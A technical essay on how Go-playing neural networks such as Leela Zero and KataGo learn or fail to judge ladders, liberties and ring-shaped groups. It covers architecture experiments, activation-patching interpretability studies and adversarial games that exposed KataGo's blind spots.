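In his GoNN experiments, Wu first removed the shortage of examples by training networks only to mark the groups that the opponent could capture in a ladder. A routine can compute the correct answer for any position, whether or not the players went on to play the ladder.

The networks learned this easily. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders that extended about ten points, close to the limit of the convolutions' reach. If the first convolution was 5×5, as in Wu's later GoNN networks, it and four blocks could carry information 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 points. Near this limit, the networks' confidence in a working ladder fell from over 95% to about 70%. They were least certain when the decisive stone was near the edge of the six-point-wide diagonal band where stones can affect the ladder.

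### Turning diagonals into columns

Wu then designed a residual block that carries information along a whole diagonal at once. To see how it works, take a 4×4 board and letter its points from *a* to *p*, row by row. Shift each row one place further right than the row above and fill the gaps with zeros:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | a | b | c | **d** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
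| Next row | 0 | e | f | **g** | h | 0 | 0 |
| Next row | 0 | 0 | i | **j** | k | l | 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 | **m** | n | o | p |

Column 4 now contains *d*, *g*, *j* and *m*, the diagonal from the upper right corner to the lower left. The block uses this arrangement as follows:

1. 3×3 convolutions compute a few "value" planes and "weight" planes from the main stack.
2. The block skews these planes as in the table.
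3. Moving down each column, it keeps a running total of value × weight and a running total of the weights. Dividing the total of value × weight by the total of the weights gives an average of everything passed so far.
4. It does the same from bottom to top, and again with the rows shifted the other way, to cover all four diagonal directions.
5. It shifts the rows back. A matrix of trained weights combines the results into a correction, which the block adds to the main stack.

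Suppose the value is +1 at a defender's stone, −1 at an attacker's stone and 0 at an empty point. The weight is 1 at stones and 0.01 at empty points. If the defender has a stone at *d* and the rest of the diagonal is empty, the average at *m* is 1 / 1.03 = 0.97. If the stone is the attacker's, the average is −0.97. The signal hardly fades with distance. On a full-size board, 18 empty points would reduce it only to 1 / 1.18 = 0.85, while ordinary 3×3 convolutions would need 18 layers to carry it as far.

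A plain average fails when several stones lie on the diagonal, because the first one the ladder meets usually decides the result. With a defender's stone at *d* and an attacker's stone at *j*, the average at *m* is zero. Wu therefore transformed the weights exponentially so that nearer stones count more. If the stone at *j* counted nine times as much as the one at *d*, the average would be about −0.8, correctly giving priority to the attacker's stone.

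With this block, a network trained on ladder labels seemed fairly accurate in test positions far beyond the reach of its convolutions. It also judged stones near the edge of the band much better. Wu gives no error rates, but the test positions included both working and broken ladders. The design builds in some Go knowledge, since a programmer chose to treat diagonals specially.

### What predicting moves does not teach

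When Wu put the same block into a network that predicts human moves, the loss was about 0.015 nats lower after 5 million training steps and slightly more than 0.010 nats lower after 12 million. The network still had not learned to read ladders, so the gain must have come from some other use of the block.

After looking through the data, Wu suspected that whether a ladder works is too closely tied to whether players start it. Suppose that strong players start 1,000 ladders, of which 970 work. The defender gives up the stone in those 970 cases and runs in the other 30. A network that always gives running a probability of 3% has an average loss of 0.135 nats on this decision, and perfect reading could reduce the loss by no more than that. If the decision comes up once in 500 moves, the reduction averaged over all moves is less than 0.0003 nats. With these invented but plausible numbers, training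 would do very little to push the network toward reading ladders.

Wu next tried to supply the reason directly by giving a network of four or five blocks a second output, which had to mark every group that was in an inescapable atari or that the opponent could put into one. A small weight on this task lowered the prediction loss by 0.003 to 0.008 nats. With that weight, the network learned captures at the edge of the board, snapbacks (in which a player sacrifices a stone to capture a larger group at once), and almost everything else except long ladders. It learned long ladders only when Wu weighted the task so heavily that its move predictions got worse.

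Adding the correct answers as an input plane worked better. The loss fell slightly further, and the network now handled most ladders well. One move before a chase would begin, its choice of move also changed depending on whether the ladder would work.

Even then, in some test positions the network did not capture stones in a working ladder, did not run from a broken one, or kept running from a ladder that its input marked as working. Wu explains that professionals rarely get into such positions, so the training games contain few examples of what to do in them. So part of the problem comes from learning from human games, regardless of what the network can compute. Wu was confident that self-play with a ladder input would quickly remove these mistakes.

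### Ladders in self-play

Self-play produces some of the missing examples, because a weak program starts broken ladders and tries to escape working ones. But as the same contributor to the Computer-go list noted, if neither side understands ladders, the result of each one is practically random. The network then gets little consistent feedback about which stones decided the result.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, but much later than other concepts, which surprised Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reports that after 19 hours of a three-day training run, the program's games showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. It gives no date or test score for ladders. The network had 20 residual blocks, more than twice the number needed to carry information across the board, so a lack of reach cannot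 explain the delay.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports a systematic test of the program of that name, which has the same number of blocks. The test used 100 games with ladders that an earlier version of the program had played on a public server. The decisive position from each game, with its rotations and reflections, gave 800 positions in total. The share of mistakes fluctuated widely during training. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed the same, rose after each cut in the rate, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts per move generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training.

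Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorize specific situations. In its announcement of the results, Facebook AI (2019) suggested that each additional step in a ladder probably requires more training. GoNN's ladder-only networks are evidence against a general version of this explanation, because a few convolutional blocks easily learned ladders of up to ten points when they had the right labels. The explanation may still be correct for longer ladders. The ELF test can't settle this, because it measured the whole program's moves and did not examine what the network had stored.

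Search also has trouble with ladders. Facebook AI points out that a long series of correct moves is unlikely even if each one is likely. At 90% per move, the chance of 30 correct moves in a row is 4%. A tree search can return to a line and correct it, so it solves the ladder given enough playouts. But Wu notes that it then has to solve the same ladder from scratch in every other variation, and there may be hundreds. A human player reads the ladder once and rereads it only when a new stone might affect it.

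### Seven versions of Leela Zero

Leela Zero's successive networks show how ladder reading changed with size and training. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the forum user xela tested seven of them on two positions with the same stones in the lower left. White can start a ladder at G4 in both. The ladder captures a black stone in one position, but in the other, black stones in the upper right corner break the ladder, so G4 is a mistake. The table gives the policy head's probability for G4 and White's choice after a search of 2,000 playouts in the position where the ladder fails.

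| Network | Blocks | G4, working ladder | G4, broken ladder | Choice when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | G4 (mistake) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | G4 (mistake) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | H3 |

The first six networks' policies hardly differ between the two positions, and five of the six give G4 slightly more probability when it is wrong. Only the 40-block network, network 258, clearly distinguishes the positions without search. The corner is 12 rows from G4, so six blocks are enough for information about it to reach G4, but the networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks evidently did not use it. Network 258 was also the latest in the series, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more blocks from the effect of more training.

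The results after search are more surprising, because the small networks avoided the mistake and the medium-sized ones did not. Network 57 needed slightly over 500 playouts to find that C3 was better than G4. Network 116 gave Black's escape at F5 a probability of only 6%, so the search gave it 34 playouts. Those playouts followed the ladder partway, to a position the network rated at 79% for White, and never reached the stones that break it. A policy that becomes confident before it is accurate can thus make the search worse.

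Small networks failed in other ways. In the working ladder, network 45 ranked C3 above the correct capture at G4. When xela ran the search for a million playouts, 967,909 went to C3 and only 13,831 to G4.

xela also noticed that a network might give Black's first escaping move a very low probability and yet strongly favour continuing once Black had made it. The likely reason is that strong versions of Leela Zero rarely ran from working ladders in self-play, so a defender who had started to run was usually right to go on. This is the same bias that Wu suspected in human games, and it seems to return in self-play as the program improves.

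Two positions are too few to show that network 258 reads ladders in general. In the same discussion, Uberdude proposed moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer broke the ladder, to check that the network was not just reacting to any black stone in the upper right. Uberdude also recalled that Leela Zero at around network 157 tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF tended to treat them as failing. ELF's later network at least partly corrected this tendency. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a 2019 forum discussion, Uberdude reported that the later network did not run from a working ladder in a professional game after a few thousand playouts, although the first network did.

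Another player, ez4u, found a failure in the slightly later network 266. After White started the working ladder, Black answered at P15, a move in the upper right that also broke the ladder. White should then have dealt with it, but the search ranked a local reply at Q14 higher. In 1.3 million playouts, it tried Black's escape only three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated chance of winning dropped within 2,000 playouts. A 15-block KataGo network, which has ladder inputs, handled the same position in 252 playouts.

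Du's *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* provides better evidence than these two positions that Leela Zero can detect ladder breakers. It identified a small part of the network that is causally responsible for detecting them.

### What ladder inputs change in play

KataGo combines self-play with ladder inputs, as Wu had proposed after GoNN. According to Wu, it never mishandles common ladders, as far as he can tell, and correctly evaluates other tactics that depend on them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* calls the ladder problem solved in KataGo, but its overview of weaknesses draws largely on discussions with Wu.

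Wu says that the ladder inputs also made KataGo weaker in rare positions where the right plan is to chase a group through a broken ladder, using the forcing moves to kill another group on the far side of the board. A famous example comes from a game by the professional Lee Sedol. In Wu's account, the network learns that a broken ladder is normally bad, so the search explores it less.

The search formula from the first section shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the chase needs an exploration bonus of 0.2 before the search tries it. For an untried move, the bonus is 1.1 × P × √(total playouts), where P is the probability the network gives the move. If P is 5% for the first move of the chase, the bonus reaches 0.2 after about 13 playouts. If P is 0.1%, it takes about 33,000. Wu accepted the trade-off because he considers ordinary ladders at least 100 times as common as positions where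 a long chase through a broken ladder is right.

Ladder inputs also cannot describe a ladder that does not exist yet. In late 2021, the forum user sunshower posted a position in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* where KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network still chose a losing move after more than 500,000 playouts. The move relied on a ladder that would start several moves later and did not work. An older KataGo network had no trouble with the position, so further training had apparently made this case worse. Wu replied that the network was misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, which he did not consider exactly a blind spot. The ladder routine checks groups that are in atari or one move from it, so it could help only after the search had reached the start of the ladder. Even then, the tactic that breaks the ladder may lie outside the simple chase that the routine follows.

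### Replacing some convolutions

Networks can also overcome the limits of convolutions with Transformer blocks, like those in the chess network from the previous section. In such a block, each intersection receives a weighted sum of the activations at all intersections, and the network computes the weights from the position.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) compared a network of ten residual blocks with one of seven residual and three Transformer blocks. They trained both to imitate a million games between strong amateurs, then froze them and trained an additional output to predict whether the defender escapes from a ladder. Half of the ladders in their data ended in escape, so always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

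On 166,500 test ladders, the purely convolutional network scored 59.15% and the mixed one 80.01%. The output ranged from −1 for capture to +1 for escape, and Ju and colleagues counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. The convolutional network's score may therefore understate what it learned. If it was undecided on 20% of the ladders, for example, it was right on 74% of the others. Still, ten residual blocks reach across the whole board, so the low score fits Wu's finding that predicting human moves does not teach a convolutional network to read long ladders. The mixed network learned from the same games, which suggests that a weak training signal can be enough when a network can more easily relate distant stones.

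On July 29, 2026, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformer models and announced that its main self-play run would switch to them. These models are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. To find out whether transformers still benefit from ladder inputs, someone would have to train one without those inputs and test it on both ordinary ladders and the rare positions where chasing a broken ladder is right.

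## Which planes carry Leela Zero's judgement of a ladder?

In the two positions xela tested, a 40-block version of Leela Zero distinguished the working ladder from the broken one without search, so some of its planes must carry that difference to the policy head. In *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, Du looked for these planes by replacing activations and measuring how much the output changed.

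### Fifty pairs of boards

Du constructed pairs of boards that contain the start of a ladder, one board with a breaker and one without. The ladder's location, its length so far and the breaker's position vary from pair to pair. Black always attacks and moves next, and the ladder always runs from the upper right to the lower left. The ladder from the earlier sections runs the other way, but it matches this setup if we rotate the board by 180 degrees. This shifts Black's move from E6 to P14 and White's breaker from Q16 to D4.

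For each board, Du recorded the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy head gives to the move that continues the ladder. Over 50 pairs, the average was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which corresponds to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. These probabilities are geometric means, which give more weight to low values than ordinary averages do. For example, 80% on one board and 20% on another would give 40% instead of 50%. The average logarithms differ by 2.45, so a breaker typically makes the ladder move about 11.6 times less likely.

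### Copying activations from one board to the other

Activation patching measures how much of this gap a part of the network accounts for:

1. Run the network on the board with a breaker and save its activations.
2. Run it on the board without a breaker, but overwrite the activations under study with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the network continue from there, and record the new log probability of the ladder move.

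Du reports the result as a percentage:

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

An effect of 0% means that the patch didn't change the ladder move's probability, and 100% means that it made the move as unlikely as if the breaker were on the board. For example, if a patch lowers the log probability from −0.925 to −2.15, the effect is −1.225 / −2.45, or 50%. The effect can also fall outside the range of 0% to 100%, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A negative effect would mean that the patch made the ladder move more likely.

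In such a run, only the patched activations carry information about the breaker, because everything else starts from a board without one. Resampling ablation switches off parts of a network by giving them activations from a different input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns it into a general test of explanations. A researcher states which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, then replaces the activations of all the other parts with those from different inputs. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should stay the same. Du describes the effect formula as a special case of the measure used in causal scrubbing.

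Setting a plane to zero or to its average is simpler than copying activations from another board, but it can give the plane values that never normally occur. Suppose a plane's value at the ladder move is 5 when there is a breaker and 1 when there is none. Zero is lower than both, and the average of 3 matches neither, so the output might change only because the value is abnormal. Copied activations have realistic values, although they may not fit with the unpatched planes.

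### Following single paths

Patching an early layer changes everything the network later computes from it. Path patching, which Du took from a study of the language model GPT-2, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), isolates the route by which one part affects another. It works best if each layer adds a separate contribution to the stack, but Leela Zero applies a ReLU after each addition. If *x* is an activation that enters a block and *f*(*x*) is the block's correction, the output is ReLU(*x* + *f*(*x*)). Du therefore defined a new correction that includes the effect of the ReLU:

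*g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* + *f*(*x*)) − *x*

We can now write the output as exactly *x* + *g*(*x*) without changing what the network computes. For an activation of 2 and a correction of 1.5, *g* is also 1.5. With the same activation and a correction of −5, the ReLU gives 0, so *g* is −2.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how to divide such a network into paths. With two blocks, the output is

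*x* + *g*₀(*x*) + *g*₁(*x* + *g*₀(*x*)).

Suppose *x* is 0 without a breaker and 1 with one, *g*₀ doubles its input, and *g*₁ triples it. The output is then 0 without a breaker and 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 with one. Ordinary patching of the first block replaces *g*₀(*x*) in both places where it occurs and gives 2 + 6 = 8. Path patching can replace it in just one place, which gives 2 for the direct path from the first block to the output and 6 for the path through the second block. The two paths that skip the first block contribute the remaining 4 of the 12. The contributions add up exactly because these blocks only multiply their input, which real blocks do not. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so Leela Zero's 40 blocks have more than a trillion.

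### How much of the network takes part

Du began by patching each of the 256 planes at every layer. The effect was below 0.1% for 13 planes and between 0.1% and 1% for another 91. Du concluded that a major part of the network is not involved in judging ladders. But the other 152 planes each had an effect of at least 1%, and if these were all separate shares of the total, they would add up to more than 100%. Some effects may be negative, or several planes may pass on the same signal, so that each patch counts it again.

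Du then measured how much each layer affects the output directly, without going through later layers. The layers before layer 10 have almost no direct effect. Most of the middle layers contribute a little, though layers 17 and 24 seem to contribute nothing, and the effects grow towards the end of the network. Some late layers do the opposite of the rest and make the ladder move less likely when there is no breaker. These layers may keep the network from becoming overconfident, but Du leaves this open. *Interpretability in the Wild* found similar behaviour in GPT-2.

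A complete map of the computation would have to cover 40 × 256 = 10,240 combinations of layer and plane, compared with 156 components in the GPT-2 study. Du decided that finding such a map would take too much computation, and that a map this large would not be very informative.

Du also counted indirect effects. For each pair of layers, this measurement includes everything the earlier layer causes through the later one, by whatever route it then reaches the output. The first five or so layers had a very large effect on this measure, which suggested that they compute features the rest of the network uses. Du therefore looked for individual planes that carry the information about the breaker.

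### Channel 118

When Du patched planes only in layers 0 to 4, channel 118 had an effect of 79.9%, and channel 244, the next most influential plane, had an effect of 15.7%. The table gives these effects as log probabilities and probabilities for the average board.

| Activations from the breaker board | Effect | Log probability of the ladder move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.925 | 39.7% |
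| Channel 244, layers 0–4 | 15.7% | −1.31 | 27.0% |
| Channel 118, layers 0–4 | 79.9% | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | −3.375 | 3.4% |

For channel 118, the calculation is −0.925 − 0.799 × 2.45 = −2.88. The patch replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 activations, 0.4% of the total in these five layers, and reduces the probability of the ladder move by a factor of about seven.

The percentages depend on the scale. Measured by probability instead of log probability, channel 118 would have an effect of 94% and channel 244 an effect of 35%, which add up to 129%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the same contribution can change a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They prefer to measure the difference between the logits of two answers.

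Such a difference would also help to rule out the possibility that the patch makes the ladder move less likely simply by damaging the network. If a patch made all 362 moves equally likely, the ladder move's log probability would be −5.89 and the effect would be 203%. Damage is an unlikely explanation for channel 118, because its new activations come from a very similar board and no other plane had nearly as large an effect. A direct check would compare the ladder move with the move that Leela Zero rates highest when there is a breaker. If channel 118 signals a breaker, patching it should make that other move more likely.

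### Why the signal appears so early

D4 is 11 columns from P14, and layer 4, the fifth block, is the first that can carry information that far. In an example Du drew, information about the breaker takes at least four layers to reach the ladder move. By layer 4, channel 118 looks drastically different on the boards with and without a breaker. The network therefore evaluates the ladder about as soon as the information can arrive, leaving 35 later layers that can use the result.

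Breakers more than 11 lines from the ladder move cannot affect it by layer 4. Du's average does not separate near breakers from distant ones, so some of the missing 20% may come from pairs in which the breaker was too far away to affect the move by that layer.

This speed is evidence that the network doesn't play out the ladder internally. Each side needs two moves to advance a ladder by one point diagonally, so a ladder from P14 to D4 takes about 40 moves. By the end of layer 4, the information has passed through only 11 convolutions. To play out the ladder, the network would have to work through about four moves per convolution, whereas a signal that there is a white stone on the path only has to travel one point per convolution.

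Du found planes that, when drawn on the board, seemed to show the ladder being played out, but they had no causal effect on the judgement. Du concluded that Leela Zero probably judges ladders with simple heuristics rather than an internal search. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied does represent future moves, perhaps because few chess combinations can be judged by checking for a piece along a line.

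### What produces the signal in channel 118

Du used path patching repeatedly to find out how the signal forms. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses this approach to trace a computation through a network. In Leela Zero, a researcher can start at channel 118, find the planes that directly affect it, then the planes that affect those, and so on back to the input. Du identified 154 important combinations of layer and plane: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. They involve 89 different planes and make up 15% of the 1,024 combinations in these layers.

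When only the paths through these 154 combinations carried information about the breaker, the effect was 31.5%, about 40% of the effect of patching channel 118 directly. On the average board, the ladder move would still have a probability of about 18%, compared with 5.6%. Du's list therefore leaves out more than half of what produces the signal.

The shortfall may come from the ReLUs rather than from many more planes that each contribute a little. Suppose a plane in layer 2 adds three inputs of 1, 1 and 0.5 to a constant of −2. With all three inputs, the sum is 0.5. Without the smallest, the sum is 0 and the ReLU outputs nothing, so leaving out 20% of the input removes the whole output. If this happens often in layers 0 to 3, keeping only the most important parts will recover much less than their individual effects suggest.

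Even a complete list would not explain the calculation, because localization, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write, identifies the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour but does not address what they compute. For example, Du's results do not show what channel 118 does when a black stone stands on the path in front of White's breaker. Leela Zero may have learned to give the nearer stone more weight, as Wu's diagonal block for GoNN does, or channel 118 may respond to any white stone on the path.

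### A breaker indicator, not a ladder detector

Du moved a black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost identical. Du therefore calls channel 118 a breaker indicator. Other planes must indicate that there is a ladder, and later layers must combine the two facts.

Patching could not have found those other planes, because both boards in each pair contain a ladder. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching identifies only the parts of a network that respond to the difference between the two inputs. To find the planes that recognize ladders, a researcher would need pairs of boards with and without a ladder, like the pair Du made by moving a black stone.

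Even "breaker indicator" may be too specific a name, because channel 118 might mark white stones that lie in a certain direction. Moving the breaker one point at a time, as Uberdude proposed, would show how closely the channel follows the edge of the ladder's path.

The plane also covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run. A network's filters don't share Go's symmetry, so one that detects stones to the lower left misses those to the upper right. Leela Zero nevertheless judges ladders about equally well in all four directions. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found what appear to be similar indicators for the other three directions, also in early layers and with large effects. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban also has different planes for the different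 directions in which it plans to push a box.

Du tested only positions with the attacker to move. More planes may carry the ladder judgement when the defender is to move. When White has to decide whether to run, the ladder breaker is one of the player's own stones, so it appears in different input planes.

### Does the network need channel 118?

Du copied activations in only one direction, from the board with a breaker to the board without one. This shows that the signal in channel 118 is enough to make the network mostly avoid the ladder. To test whether the signal is also necessary, a researcher would have to do the reverse and remove it from a board with a breaker. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give very different results.

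If the contributions simply add up, removing the signal would leave only 20.1% of the effect, and the probability of the ladder move would rise from 3.4% to about 24%. But other planes might act as a backup that makes little difference while channel 118 is working. If the backup could produce 80% of the effect on its own, the probability would rise only to 5.6%. Du's measurements are compatible with both possibilities. Backups occur in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disrupted one.

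*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues more generally that the combinations of activations an experiment produces determine which mechanisms it can distinguish, before anyone looks at the outputs. For channel 118, Du produced three combinations, in which the network had no information about the breaker, all of it, or only the information in channel 118. Du did not produce the combination in which the board has a breaker and only channel 118 lacks the information.

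### Beyond the fifty pairs

Du used only two starting lengths because Leela Zero judges shorter and longer ladders much worse. Longer ladders have less of the chase left, but Du attributes the poor judgement to their rarity in the training games, since players almost never play ladders out. The 79.9% therefore applies to ladders that the network judges well, and channel 118 may matter less, or give the wrong signal, in the others.

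The boards are also simpler than in real games, where a threat that the attacker has to answer can break a ladder too. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* reports that Leela Zero and similar programs sometimes lost games because they played a ladder that did not work. Ju and colleagues took their test ladders from human games, and testing channel 118 on a similar collection could show how often it gives the right signal in ordinary positions.

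xela's results suggest that the 40-block network can judge at least some ladders on fuller boards, and in another direction. In those positions, White's ladder runs from the lower left to the upper right, so a different plane would presumably carry the signal. The two positions are unsuitable for patching as they stand, however, because they have different stones in all three of the other corners. The copied activations would include much more than the breaker.

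As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a follow-up on Leela Zero. The 2023 study suggests examining earlier and smaller versions of Leela Zero, which could not read ladders, to find out when the ability appeared. If a breaker indicator appeared in the same version in which the network's play improved, this would support Du's account independently of the 50 pairs.

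Broken ladders that the network still plays would be equally useful. If channel 118 gives no signal on them, the early layers have failed to detect the breaker. If it gives a signal, the error arises in later layers, as in the chess puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, where late layers replaced a winning move that earlier layers had ranked first.

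## Do the planes count liberties and eyes?

A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone, as the first section showed. Leela Zero's mistakes suggest that it learned something less exact. Issue 877 on the program's project page collects positions where the network does not detect that a large group is in atari, or that a certain move would put it in atari. Wu concludes that these networks learn layer upon layer of heuristics that almost always work, and that training leaves the rare exceptions uncorrected. According to Wu, the networks handle small groups without trouble and make these errors with large, often spiky ones.

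Wu also found that these errors disappeared when a network received liberty counts as input. KataGo's input marks every group with one, two or three liberties, but a program trained to beat it still found exceptions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the program's attack after about 220 million training steps. The program gave up most of the board, let KataGo build a large group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo, playing without search, often lost everything by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected.

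The input marked the liberties before that move but, unlike AlphaGo's planes, not how many would remain afterwards. The attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move (visits measure the amount of search, much like playouts). A search can try the connecting move, and the input for the next position then marks the atari.

### Carrying information along a group

Distance is part of the difficulty, and Wu tried two ways to overcome it in the GoNN experiments. The first was chain pooling, in which the network takes the maximum of a plane over all the stones in a group and writes that number at each stone. If one stone has a 1 for "the opponent has just destroyed an eye here" and the others have 0, every stone in the group has a 1 after a single step, even if the group is 40 stones long.

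In one test position, a group had just lost an eye at the bottom and needed to make another at the top. An ordinary network found the right move when the top was near, but not when it was as far away as S19. With chain pooling, the network suggested S19 at any distance if the stones were solidly connected, and it partly succeeded even when the chain had a gap. It also did better in large capturing races.

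However, chain pooling takes a maximum, so it cannot add up liberties. If three stones in a row have local counts of 3, 2 and 3, chain pooling writes 3 at each stone, although the group has 8 liberties. Chain pooling can spread an important fact along a group, but the convolutions still have to do any counting.

The second method, dilated convolution, uses a 3×3 filter with gaps between its nine points, so that it reaches two or three points away instead of one. Wu used dilated filters for a third of the planes in the first convolution of every residual block after the first. In a five-block network, this extends the reach from 15 points to as many as 23, including the policy head. The changed network made a distant second eye in two test positions where the ordinary one did not, and in a third it answered a move that filled a distant liberty in a capturing race.

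Neither method clearly improved the network as a whole.

| Change to the network | Effect on loss | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| One chain-pooling block, 32 planes | 0.010 nats worse after 64 million steps | Won 292 of 600 games against the old network |
| Two chain-pooling blocks, 64 planes each | 0.005 nats better after 10 million steps | No result given |
| Dilated convolutions | No noticeable change | 19 to 25 Elo points stronger in a 14-block network |

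The last gain is smaller than the 74 points that once separated two identically trained networks. A 14-block network can already carry information across the board, so it also had less to gain from longer reach. Wu suggests that positions with a distant eye or liberty may be too rare to affect the results much. If so, training also does little to make a network learn exact counts in those positions.

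### Fighting liberties

Even a network that judges captures perfectly might not contain a literal liberty count. Wu expects it to represent something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a white group has two liberties, an eye and an outside point where Black would be in atari if he played without connecting first. Black has to connect, fill the outside liberty and then play in the eye, so the group has three fighting liberties.

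The difference can decide a capturing race. Suppose neither group can escape, White moves first, and Black's group has three liberties that White can fill one after another. By the literal count, White needs three moves to capture and Black needs two, so Black should win. But Black actually needs three moves too, so White, moving first, wins the race.

If a linear probe were trained to predict literal liberties, an output of three for White's group would count as an error, even though three is the number that matters. The probe's accuracy could therefore fall from one layer to the next while the network's evaluation improves. To find out which count a layer contains, a researcher would have to choose positions where the two counts differ and train a probe for each count.

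Fighting liberties are hard to label, though. The same group may have four in a race against one neighbour and six against another, because some of the opponent's preparatory moves are needed in only one of the races. A ko can make any whole number wrong, because the number of moves then depends on who wins the ko. Du said in a 2023 discussion with Wu that some researchers had looked into a problem related to liberty counting in Go networks but had made little progress.

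Wu recommends starting with eyes instead. A network only has to distinguish no eyes, one eye, and two or more, and a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. An error in the eye count should therefore have a clear effect on the evaluation, while an error in the liberty count might have none, since nine liberties are often no better than seven.

### Groups that form a ring

The best evidence about eye counting comes from cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. KataGo misjudged these groups so badly that the attacking program, after further training, won 973 of 1,000 games against it. KataGo was searching 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, while the attacker played at about the level of a novice. The attacker induced KataGo to surround a small group, then surrounded the resulting ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated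 its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no problems because they fit within a few layers' reach and occur constantly. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with such rings, and all three made the same error, so its cause is not specific to KataGo.

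### Two planes in layer 26

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also looked for the error inside KataGo's 40-block network. The researchers used pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones, with the ring closed on one board and open on the other. They chose the changes so that the best move, which player was ahead and the safety of every group stayed the same. As a control, they added a pair with the ring open on both boards.

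They ran the network without search and recorded the activations of one convolution in each residual block. In their numbering, layer 1 is the input convolution and layer 26 belongs to the 25th block. They also compared nine successive versions of the network. The fifth was the one the attacker had beaten, and the last two had been trained on positions with cyclic groups.

The researchers compared the versions on one board with a closed ring. For each layer, they took the largest difference between a version's activations and those of the fifth version, and divided it by the fifth version's largest activation. The versions differed little up to about layer 11. The newest version then gradually diverged from the rest, and the gap was pronounced from about layer 16, especially around layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the differences over each plane, both retrained versions diverged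 from the others after layer 21.

The researchers infer that the misjudgement probably happens in the later layers. But this comparison shows where retraining changed the network, which may not be where the original error occurs. If an early layer counted an eye twice, retraining could leave that layer unchanged and stop a later one from using the count. The activations would then first differ in the later layer.

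In layer 26, two or three planes differed over the entire board between the fifth version and the newest one, most clearly M4 and K15. These names give the planes' places in a plot of all 256 planes, not points on the Go board. The same planes stood out when the researchers then used only the fifth version and compared the two boards in each pair.

| Pair of boards | What changes | The ring's stones | M4 and K15 |
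|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead | Differ strongly |
| From a human's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead | Differ strongly |
| Based on the attacker's game | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Differ, but less |
| Control | One stone moves, ring open on both boards | Alive | No unusual difference |

The control makes it unlikely that these planes respond to every small change. But the researchers warn that M4 and K15 may not be the root of the problem, because activations in earlier layers already differ between the versions. They describe the two planes as the most strongly affected and suggest starting further study there.

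M4 and K15 might represent an estimate of who is ahead instead of rings. That would fit every row of the table. In the first two pairs, KataGo's evaluation changes a lot when the ring opens, because the network treats the group as dead only then. In the third pair, the group is alive on both boards, so the estimate should change less, and in the control it should hardly change. Retraining also changed the evaluation of rings, which would explain why the same planes differed between versions. The differences change sign depending on whose turn it is, as expected if the estimate is from the point of view of the player to move.

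A simple test would be to raise the komi, which KataGo receives as an input, by 30 points and leave the stones unchanged. If M4 and K15 change over the whole board, they track the lead. If they stay the same, a link with rings becomes more plausible. The study also did not patch the planes, so it does not show whether KataGo's evaluation depends on them.

### Counting the same eye twice

Wu's explanation is that convolutions could pass subtotals of liberties or eyes from stone to stone. In an open chain, each liberty or eye reaches a given stone by only one route, so the stone can add what arrives from both sides. In a ring, there are two routes to every stone, and a subtotal can also return to where it started. Unless the subtotal records where it came from, the network counts the same liberty or eye again. Wu first described this for liberties in 2023 and was more than 70% confident that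 it was roughly right. Wu later argued that tests of the networks' outputs suggest the same error with eyes.

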